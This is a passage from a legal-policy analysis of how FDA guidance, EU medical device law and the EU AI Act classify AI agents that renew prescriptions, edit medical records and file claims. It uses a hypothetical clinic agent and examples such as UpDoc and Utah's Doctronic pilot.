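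Under the new policy, software may recommend one specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also predict a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not the risk over the next 24 hours. For chronic back pain, it may recommend a single course of care, such as referral to a surgeon, but FDA would still regulate the software if the pain came from a recent injury. In several examples, FDA specifies that a professional should review, revise and finalize the output.

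The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA didn't explain how developers should judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The firm also notes that documentation tools may now draft a report summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, as long as the software doesn't analyze the image and a provider stays involved.

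FDA also stopped treating urgency as a reason to fail criterion 3. The change has a limited effect because software for urgent decisions still fails criterion 4, which also disqualifies it from the new discretion.

These changes answer much of Gottlieb's objection for software that advises. A record system can now suggest one antibiotic to a doctor without its maker first seeking clearance. The changes don't help software that places the order itself, but the objection is weaker there, because the case for leaving advisory tools alone is that a doctor can check their advice, and a doctor can't do that when an agent acts first.

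### A grid for generative AI

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of August 18, 2026, addresses software that acts. It covers devices built on generative AI, which accept open-ended requests and may respond differently when a request is repeated. FDA asks 26 questions and suggests assessing the risk of each software function on two axes.

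The first axis is what the function does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Supervised action**, in which the software acts under a health care professional's supervision.
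- **Autonomous action**, in which it acts alone.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. FDA compares software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both act, but the second is much riskier even with similar supervision. Unnecessary antibiotics usually do little harm, whereas a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by bleeding. Software that only gives information can also rank high on this axis. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA puts advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy near the bottom, and advice on chest pain or insulin doses near the top.

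*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm, the two quantities in standard risk analysis for medical devices. Autonomy removes a chance to catch the software's errors, so more of them reach patients, even though the software is wrong no more often. How much the probability of harm rises therefore depends on how good the human review was.

FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if the software avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can start with general information and end in instructions, so FDA is considering whether to assess realistic conversations as a whole. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider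 realistic outputs and user interactions, as well as their own product claims, when deciding whether a function is a device. Looking beyond product claims would make it harder for companies to sell a capable agent under a modest description.

FDA may also rank functions higher when users can't easily check them, as with patients and possibly general practitioners using a specialist's tool. FDA has similar concerns about software that measures something or processes a signal.

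FDA suggests modeling testing before sale on how doctors train. The maker would first run the finished product through standardized tests, then confirm its performance under realistic conditions. The second step could use "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a live clinic but its outputs don't affect care. This works well for software that gives one answer at a time, but an agent's later steps depend on how other systems respond to its earlier ones. In shadow mode, for example, a pharmacy never receives the agent's prescription and so never rejects it. The maker would have to simulate those responses.

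FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, strongly favors this trade because a study before launch covers only one version of a product. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The trade has an extra drawback for agents because monitoring detects a wrong action only after the agent has taken it. Monitoring is therefore more attractive for actions that can be undone.

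### Agents and irreversible actions

FDA treats agentic systems separately in the paper. According to Hall Render, some uses may fall outside device law, including care coordination, clinical documentation and contacting patients. An agent's function may be a device when it controls another medical device or "takes clinically significant action". The second condition doesn't require a connected device, so an agent that writes only to a chart or a pharmacy's computer could qualify.

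Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is asking whether AI agents need additional evaluation or oversight because they act over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. The standardized tests would include one element specifically for agents, which Innolitics summarizes as checking whether the agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and has "human checkpoints before irreversible actions". Another element covers prompt injection, in which outside text, such as a line hidden in a document, causes the model to follow someone else's instructions.

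A checkpoint before an irreversible action is a sensible idea, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. A clinic can usually cancel a prescription renewal until the patient collects the drug, so sending one is technically reversible. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and if nobody reviews the renewals, the patient may take the wrong dose for weeks before anyone does. A better test is probably whether someone is likely to catch and reverse the error before it does harm.

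FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't address whether FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA also doesn't explain which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III.

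The first gap matters most for agents. The grid applies only to devices, so a function that qualifies for an exclusion is not placed on it, however autonomously it acts. An agent that files insurance claims without human review would be at the far end of the activity axis, but the exclusion for administrative software keeps it from being placed on the grid.

### Responses to the paper

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

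The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to think about risk, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber, a business federation, wants FDA to first decide whether each function is a device under section 520(o), then publish objective criteria and worked examples for placing functions on the axes. Otherwise, it argues, companies will describe similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

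The Chamber also wants the consequences axis to reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. This proposal seems less sound, because the activity axis already accounts for supervision. Counting it twice would give a supervised agent a low score on both axes, even if the supervisor approves everything without reading it. The grid would be more informative if the consequences axis measured only the harm an uncaught error would cause.

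In Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, groups representing health care providers argue that FDA should make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for the model, which a clinic has no practical way to test in depth. It is weaker for an agent's permissions, since the clinic often chooses which systems the agent can change and whether anyone approves its actions.

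A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance. There is no sign of a draft yet, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Covington notes that in the meantime FDA set policy through decisions about individual products.

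### A cleared conversational agent

FDA cleared the conversational software UpDoc on December 23, 2025 (K253281). Innolitics calls it the first FDA-cleared agent that uses a large language model. UpDoc went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

FDA cleared a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, not a language model that makes medical decisions on its own. Innolitics describes the design as conversation on the outside and "a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that the language model handles the conversation, while fixed rules that give the same answer for the same inputs handle the clinical part.

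This division may explain two reports that seem to contradict the UpDoc clearance. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no authorized device that appeared to use generative AI, and MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used it "in a regulated way". Both could be consistent with the clearance if generative AI counts as part of a device only when it produces the clinical output. But a model that conducts the conversation can still cause clinical errors, such as by mishearing a number and passing it to the rules.

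The design may offer one way to get an agent through device review. The developer confines the model to tasks such as understanding what the patient means, and writes the treatment rules in ordinary code that a reviewer can read and test. In a clinic agent built this way, the model would find the laboratory result, but fixed rules would determine whether the renewal could go ahead. This would partly solve the problem of separating an agent's functions, but the agent could handle only the cases its rules cover.

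### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah allowed a pilot of AI prescription renewals without any comparable FDA decision. Constantin reports that Utah was the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. The program runs in a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends certain rules for a trial. Supporters hope it will relieve a severe shortage of clinicians, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026).

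Utah could waive its own requirements for the pilot, but not federal law, so the pilot also depends on FDA not intervening. The agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, the Associated Press reports. It could change that position without changing any rule, and the signal is not a finding that the software, Doctronic, is exempt. The decision-support exclusion would be hard to claim, because Doctronic deals directly with patients and, in the final phase, no professional reviews a recommendation before the renewal goes out.

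Apart from its fixed list of medicines, the pilot's main safeguard is physician review, which decreases over three phases. On FDA's activity axis, the first phase is supervised action, and the third is autonomous action for every request that the software doesn't pass to a clinician. The second phase is harder to classify because decisions go to the pharmacy before physicians review them. Physicians can still correct the system and perhaps contact the patient, and their review is valuable for finding patterns of error, but for the individual patient this phase is closer to autonomous action.

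The results so far provide little evidence about safety. The AI's low completion rate, about a quarter of requests by September, could mean that the system is suitably cautious, that many requests were ineligible, or that it works poorly. To tell these apart, Utah would need to publish how often reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and what happened to the patients. The number of renewals in each phase also limits which errors the review can find. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will contain none.

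### Step 3 on FDA's grid

Where the clinic agent's prescription renewal falls on the activity axis depends on what the physician does, and so does its chance of qualifying as exempt decision support. FDA has not ruled on any of these arrangements, so the placements below are inferences from its criteria and examples.

| Arrangement | Position on the activity axis | Decision-support exclusion |
|---|---|---|
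| The agent suggests a renewal and a physician writes the prescription | Action-directing information | Possible if it offers options; otherwise enforcement discretion if renewal is the only appropriate option |
| The agent prepares the renewal and a physician approves it before it goes out | Supervised action | Doubtful, because the advice may qualify but sending the prescription does not |
| The agent sends the renewal and a physician reviews it later | Between supervised and autonomous | No |
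| The agent sends the renewal and nobody at the practice reviews it | Autonomous action | No |

The maker might argue that a professional is still involved even in the last row, because FDA counts pharmacists as health care professionals and the pharmacist could refuse to fill the prescription or call the practice. But a prescription directs treatment, so it fits criterion 3 poorly. It also usually comes without the laboratory result, the range the agent applied or the reasons for continuing the drug, all of which the pharmacist would need for the independent review in criterion 4.

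The position on the consequences axis depends on the drug and the patient. Renewing a mild skin cream in error would rank low, while renewing digoxin for a patient with low potassium would rank much higher, because low potassium makes the drug more toxic. Refusing a renewal can also do harm if the patient then goes without a drug they need. FDA similarly counts both too much and too little escalation as errors. One agent could therefore occupy several places on the grid. The maker can narrow that range by limiting the agent to a list of lower-risk medicines, as Utah did, or by requiring approval only for the riskier ones.

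If FDA regards a prescription as a clinically significant action, the last row is probably a device function, and for some drugs it would be in the highest-risk corner of the grid. A practice might move from the second row to the fourth just by turning off approval. FDA's questions about changes after sale focus on updates by the device maker, changes in the model over time, and updates by the model's supplier. These don't include a customer's decision to stop reviewing prescriptions, which could increase the risk more than any of them.

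## European device law: storage, communication and simple search

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The EU has no statutory list of excluded software like the one the US Congress wrote in 2016. Its exemption for software that only handles data comes from guidance on the definition, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), usually cited as MDCG 2019-11. The group represents all the member states, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found that the June 2025 revision clarified the guidance but made no substantive changes.

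For the clinic agent, European device law is stricter than American law about software that advises a doctor, but more lenient about software that writes to a patient's record.

### Five questions

The flowchart in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* sets out the test as five questions:

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that turns input data into output data?
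2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, software that drives or influences a hardware device, or one of certain non-medical products that the device rules also cover?
3. Does it do anything to data other than storage, archival, communication or simple search?
4. Is that action for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it meet the definition of medical device software, which requires a medical purpose?

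If the answer to the second question is yes, the device rules cover the software regardless of the remaining answers. An agent that adjusts an infusion pump would be covered for this reason, and it would similarly fail FDA's requirement that the software not control a connected device. Other software is covered only if the answers to the last three questions are all yes.

The third question contains the exemption, which is worded broadly. The guidance defines communication as the flow of information from a source to a receiver, whatever the receiver then does with it. This covers sending a prescription to a pharmacy as well as sending a laboratory report. Simple search is narrower and means retrieving records by matching their metadata, such as a date or patient number, against search terms. A May 2025 draft of the revision adds that a search is no longer simple if it contributes to a medical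 purpose, and gives search by natural language processing as an example. An agent that reads through a chart to find the result that matters for a renewal may therefore go beyond simple search, even if it writes nothing.

The fourth question exempts software that only compiles population data, keeps a disease register or offers generic treatment pathways. This exemption doesn't cover the clinic agent, because it always works on an individual patient's file.

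The fifth question excludes software for invoicing, staff planning, email and word processing from device law, however much it processes the data. An agent that chooses billing codes and files the claim is therefore outside device law, as it is in the United States. But software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose.

The risk of harm to patients, including from a malfunction, is expressly not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. It affects only how strictly the law regulates software that already qualifies. FDA can in principle bring some excluded functions back under device law if they are likely to cause serious harm, but the European guidance describes no such power. The device regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, lets the Commission decide case by case whether a product falls within it, but the Commission would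 still have to apply the same definition.

### Snitem and Philips France

The leading case on this definition began with a French decree. From January 2015, France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. To get one, the software had to meet minimum safety standards, carry no advertising, support prescribing by generic name and help reduce the cost of treatment.

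Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul parts of the decree. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device and carried the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules. Member states may not create further obstacles to CE-marked devices. Lexgo's *Court of Justice Finds Prescription-support Software to Be a Medical Device* (2017) identifies the Philips product as Intellispace Critical Care and Anesthesia. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether software counts as a medical device if it has no direct effect on the body but one of its functions checks a patient's data for excessive doses, interacting drugs and contraindications, which are reasons not to give a drug.

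In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court of Justice held that software that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering is a medical device. The Court examined the software's purpose and then its action. Use in a medical setting alone does not make software a device, because the manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose. The comparison software has such a purpose, but software whose sole purpose is "archiving, collecting and transmitting data" does not. The Court's examples of exempt software included a program that gives the doctor the generic name of a drug and one that shows the contraindications in the drug maker's instructions. Software that only repeats the drug maker's warning about kidney disease is therefore exempt, but software that checks the warning against the patient's records is not.

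The Court held that software need not act directly on the body to be a device. Lawmakers had focused on the software's purpose, not on how it produces its effect on the patient. Requiring direct action would have excluded much of the software they had deliberately added to the definition in 2007.

This reasoning gives no weight to the doctor's decision. In the United States, a drug-interaction warning can be exempt decision support if the doctor can independently review the basis for it. In the EU, the same warning makes the software a device, even though the doctor makes the final choice. Likewise, software that only transmits a prescription doesn't become a device just because nobody reviewed the prescription first. The American exemption assumes that a person decides what happens next, and that assumption is largely absent from the European test.

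### Dividing an agent into modules

The Court also ruled that when a product combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify them. The case arose under an older directive, but the current guidance keeps this approach. The modules it lists as non-medical are those that store a patient's history, send invoices, connect to the social security system for reimbursement or link to prescription and dispensing systems. A module that gives expert help with clinical decisions is a device.

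Most of the clinic agent's tools appear on that list, but the list describes connections to other systems and leaves open how to classify the model that decides when to use them. A maker could cite the tools to argue that nearly everything the agent does is exempt. However, if the model compares the laboratory result with the drug and then calls the pharmacy tool, the model performs the medical function, and the same model also runs the chart and billing tools.

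The revised guidance makes it harder to separate medical from non-medical modules in a purely formal way. Each medical module must meet the rules independently, and the manufacturer must also show that the whole configuration is safe. The manufacturer must consider how the software acquires its data and should not leave out non-medical functions that the medical module needs to work. In one example, a medical module runs through the interface of an unregulated host platform, and the module's manufacturer has to assess that interface too. A forum post, *Clarification on MDCG 2019-11 revision June 2025*, describes a business practice this could affect, in which companies sold a certified module to several integrators, who added data entry, storage and display without any device assessment of their own.

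A manufacturer can divide an agent in this way by keeping the renewal rule in fixed code, as in UpDoc's design, and treating that code as the medical module. The manufacturer would still have to assess whether the language model gives the rule the right potassium value. If the model makes the renewal decision while planning its other work, there is no boundary between the medical module and the rest of the agent. Treating the whole agent as the device then seems the better reading, although neither the Court nor the guidance addresses the case.

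### Rule 11 and the outside assessor

If software counts as a device, its risk class determines who checks it. The manufacturer of a class I device can generally declare conformity itself. For classes IIa, IIb and III, the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body, an independent organization designated for this purpose, to assess the device before sale.

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

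The Medical Device Coordination Group offers an illustrative table for the first part of the rule, adapted from an international framework:

| Patient's situation | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

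The table resembles the grid in FDA's 2026 discussion paper, but its columns all concern information, while the columns in FDA's grid range from information to autonomous action. Read literally, Rule 11 could even let the maker of an agent that acts alone claim class I, the lowest-risk class, under "all other software", because such an agent gives nobody any information to decide on. The guidance closes most of this gap by treating the first part of the rule as generally applicable to all medical device software.

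Human involvement affects the class under Rule 22, which covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed. In the guidance's example, software that adapts its own treatment of depression to diagnostic feedback is in class III. If a specialist instead uses the software's output to choose the therapy, the software is in class IIa. Rule 22 probably doesn't cover an agent that renews prescriptions, because the drug, not the software, provides the treatment. Still, losing human review raises the class by two levels in the depression example, a much larger effect than any it has under Rule 11.

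### From device law into the AI Act

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. The device regulations are on the list, so AI software in class IIa or above normally meets both conditions. Class I software normally fails the second. (Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, is a separate route to high-risk status.)

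The AI Act's duties for high-risk products, which include risk management and human oversight, will apply from August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date in July 2026. A system already on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This helps makers of agents less than makers of scanners, because agents' models and tools change often. The notified body will check the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited.

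The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The provider determines that purpose, under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Three new paragraphs in Article 6 add detail:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimization, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
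- **Article 6(1b)** overrides that exclusion if the system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** provides that an outside assessment doesn't count toward Article 6(1) if the product needs it only for other risks, such as radio interference.

The exclusion covers automation only when it is unrelated to safety. Anyone selling an agent will want to use it, since nearly everything an agent does could be called automation. But the override depends on what a failure would do, whatever purpose the provider states. This is a better test for agents than the one in device law, which ignores the risk of harm when deciding whether software is a device at all.

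The exclusion in Article 6(1a) and its override in Article 6(1b) concern only safety components. If a company adds an agent to a glucose monitor's software and the agent only books appointments, Article 6(1a) probably applies. If the agent also decides which low readings to pass on to a nurse, its failure could endanger the patient, so it is a safety component. The exclusion does not apply to an agent that is itself a medical device, because that agent is the product and not a component of one. An agent that is neither a device nor part of one stays outside Article 6(1) even if its failure could injure someone.

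The override could also apply when a maker separates an exempt module that writes to charts from a regulated module that renews prescriptions. If the renewal module relies on a medication list that the chart module maintains, an error in the list could lead to a dangerous renewal. The chart module might then be a safety component of the device, although device law alone would leave it unregulated.

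These device regulations may soon change. The Commission proposed a revision on December 16, 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would relax the classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee approved the proposal with some changes. The proposal was still under discussion in September 2026. If the final law put prescribing software in class I, its maker would generally need no notified body, and Article 6(1) would no longer apply to it. Lawmakers could also break the link between device law and the AI Act by amending the AI Act. In July 2026 they moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of that Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices where they were.

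### Steps 2 and 3 in Europe

In step 2, copying the laboratory result into the chart is storage and communication, so it is exempt, as in the United States. Entering a medication change that the physician has just made is also record-keeping. The European guidance exempts record systems that only replace paper files. Unlike the American exemption, it does not require health care professionals to create or review the records, so an unchecked entry is not a problem in itself.

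The result changes if the agent works out what the medication list should contain. Removing a drug because of a laboratory result modifies medical information for the purpose of treatment, which suggests that the software is a device. Reconciling the clinic's list with the pharmacy's is harder to classify. Matching brand names to generic names resembles the Court's example of exempt software. But detecting that one of two doses is too high for the patient is a function of the software that the Court treated as a device in the Snitem case.

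Sending the renewal in step 3 is exempt when considered alone. The guidance mentions prescriptions among the messages that ordinary communication systems carry, and it treats a link to a dispensing system as non-medical. If a physician has decided on the renewal and the agent only delivers it, the agent is communicating the physician's decision.

The clinic agent, however, also decides whether the renewal should go out, by checking the patient's result against the requirements for the drug. The European guidance exempts laboratory software that compares a result with limits the user has set, which is more lenient than FDA's treatment of an out-of-range flag in a laboratory system as a device function. But the European exemption covers changes in how software presents results that people can already read without it. The clinic agent uses the comparison to continue a treatment, which is much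 closer to what the software in Snitem does.

That decision function is probably a device in at least class IIa, and it could be in class III for a drug such as digoxin, where a wrong renewal might kill the patient. A notified body would have to assess it, and from August 2028 it would probably also be a high-risk AI system. Adding a physician's approval would not change much in the EU, because the agent would still be making the kind of patient-specific check that the Court held to be a device function. In the United States, by contrast, an agent that only recommends the renewal to a physician may fall outside device regulation.

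## The EU AI Act: narrow procedural and preparatory tasks

An agent that European device law does not cover can still be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 6(1) of the Act covers AI in products, and Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems. Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market or into service, intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Those uses include screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems because they do only narrow procedural, preparatory or similar work.

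The European Commission's guidelines on these provisions are still a draft. They were due on February 2, 2026, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission released the draft on May 19. The consultation closed on July 23, and no final version appears to have followed by early December, so the examples may still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding.

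### What counts as an AI system

Software that is not an AI system cannot be high-risk under the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making software does not meet this definition.

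The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude basic data processing from the definition of an AI system. This means software that follows fixed instructions written by people, without learning, reasoning or modeling. A database program that sorts records by date is an example.

An agent built on a language model easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, because it infers from each result which tool to call next. The tools it calls may not meet that definition. For example, a script that closes every benefits application 30 days after the last letter is not an AI system by itself, although it may harm applicants more than an AI tool that sorts their mail. If an agent decides when to run the script, the script should probably be treated as part of the agent, and the Act then applies to the combination.

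### Annex III as a closed list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has its own list of high-risk uses, which the European Commission treats as exhaustive. An agent whose actions are not listed is therefore not high-risk under Annex III, even if it works in one of these areas and its actions have serious effects. The Commission must review the lists every year and can add uses by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but only under conditions set in the Act.

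Annex III does not list most of the clinic agent's work. It mentions health care only in a few narrow places, such as emergency triage, the pricing of health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services. It does not list renewing a prescription, changing a medication list, or sending a record to a specialist. It lists evaluating a person's creditworthiness but not taking money from that person's account, so an agent that debits the wrong patient is not high-risk under Annex III. The prescription renewal in step 3 could still be high-risk through device law.

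It also matters who uses the system. In step 4, the clinic agent files a claim, which is not a listed use. But if a public health insurer uses AI to decide whether the patient is entitled to the treatment, that system probably falls under point 5(a) of Annex III. This point covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not cover an agent that a claimant uses to work out their own eligibility and file the application. One of the Commission's examples also excludes AI that matches people with public support services and fills in their application forms. The Commission also excludes tax remission, on the ground that it is not a benefit as such, even though it may be worth as much to the recipient.

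Because the list is closed, a company can check before launch whether its product is on it, and most AI systems avoid duties that would add cost and little safety. But the list sorts systems by subject, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The test doesn't consider write access, so an agent with permission to delete all of a company's customer records is usually not high-risk, while a program that scores job applicants is, even if it can't change any records. Other laws and other parts of the AI Act, such as its bans and transparency rules, still apply to an unlisted agent, but the Act's requirements for risk management and human oversight do not.

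### The four conditions of the filter

A system with a listed use can escape high-risk status by meeting any one of four conditions. It must be intended to do one of these things:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
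- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider does not also have to prove that the system poses no significant risk. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), which require that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Recital 53 says this means that the system has no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. The filter is available only for Annex III systems. A medical device that is high-risk under Article 6(1) can't use it, even if the device does only clerical work.

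Condition (a) covers changes to the format, structure or presentation of data. A university may use AI to sort applications by the level of study that applicants chose, as long as the software doesn't judge whether the applicants are suitable. The Commission's longest example is a system for visa files. It scans documents, converts them to text, puts them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. The system can be exempt if it does not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, label them as more or less useful, assess credibility or suggest next steps.

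The bar on suggesting next steps could be a problem for agents, since they work by choosing their next step. The sensible reading is that it covers only next steps in the applicant's case. Deciding to open the second attachment after the first is a step in the agent's own work and doesn't change the applicant's position, whereas deciding to ask for an interview is a step in the case.

Under condition (b), a person must have finished the work and reached a result before the AI is used on it. In one example, a consultancy's managers write promotion reports and assign ratings, then a writing assistant clarifies the language and flags wording that may be biased. The managers must check the revised text. The Commission stresses that legislators chose "improve" and not "review", so a tool that produces a substantially different result does not qualify. The improvement must not change the legal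 or economic position of the people affected.

Under this last limit, AI that flags an arithmetic error in an official's finished benefits calculation can be exempt as quality assurance. An agent that corrects the error and changes the payment fails condition (b), even if its arithmetic is right, because it has altered the applicant's economic position.

Condition (c) allows the software a more substantive role. It may compare a finished decision with earlier ones and flag differences, and a person may then change the decision. For example, a benefits administration could use AI to look for inconsistencies in past eligibility checks. But the system may not propose outcomes in live cases, or work out its own criteria from old decisions and apply them to new cases. The human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and cover everything the original assessor considered. An agent would not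 meet the condition if it reversed an unusual decision on its own, or after a supervisor only glanced at an alert.

Condition (d) covers work that comes before the assessment, such as indexing, searching and linking files. The Commission looks at what role the task plays in the decision and how close it is to the final human choice. A system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can be preparatory, because this information is general. A chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. Software that compiles employees' attendance records into a monthly report can also be exempt, but the example assumes it doesn't score or flag anyone.

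The Commission's most doubtful example is AI that summarizes medical reports for an official who decides on health care benefits. It regards this as procedural and preparatory, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But summarizing involves choosing what to include, and software that leaves out a secondary diagnosis has in effect labeled it as less useful, which the Commission forbids in the visa example. If the official reads only the summary, the omission may determine the decision. The exemption is therefore sound only if officials go back to the reports, which a provider can require in its instructions but can't ensure.

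### Human review and profiling

A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, which determines whether it has a listed use. An agent that recommends refusing a benefit is high-risk whether it sends the refusal itself or waits for an official to approve it. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it would be odd if it were also a way to avoid that status. The American exclusion for clinical decision support, by contrast, depends on a professional being able to check the advice.

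In classification, human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software only improves finished work. In another of the Commission's examples, AI transcribes and summarizes a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant. It can be exempt because the official was present and can check the summary. Human review can therefore be necessary for an exemption, but it is never enough on its own. If an office tells its staff to stop checking such summaries, the exemption may no longer cover its use of the software, even though the software has not changed.

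The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behavior. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that rates the risk of shipments is not profiling, because it evaluates goods and not people. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to check whether hiring decisions depart from past patterns. This could meet condition (c), but the software is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters, even though they are staff and not applicants.

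An agent could start profiling through a minor feature. Suppose it records how quickly each applicant replies to letters, then uses these records to predict who will miss a deadline. Its maker may have added this only to time reminders well, but the agent is now predicting people's behavior from their personal data. If it works on a use the Act lists as high-risk, it no longer qualifies for the exemption.

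### Agents and linked components

Paragraph 75 of the draft is meant to stop a provider from dividing an agent into pieces that each qualify for the filter. For example, one component might extract data from an application, a second might look up the rules, and a third might draft a reply. When several AI systems form a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as a single system, so an exemption for one module doesn't apply. The paragraph extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

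The rule matters most for teams of agents or chains of separate products. A single agent that uses one model for every step is already one AI system, so its provider has nothing to combine. Under paragraph 75, the exempt parts of a combined system become high-risk along with the rest, whereas under US device law a product's exempt functions stay exempt even alongside regulated ones.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and its outputs do not materially influence the examination of an individual case by structuring or feeding it. A tool that translates an office's general leaflets would pass this test even if it runs on the same server as a system that scores applications. A tool that extracts each applicant's income for the scoring system would probably fail, since a wrong figure leads directly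 to a wrong score.

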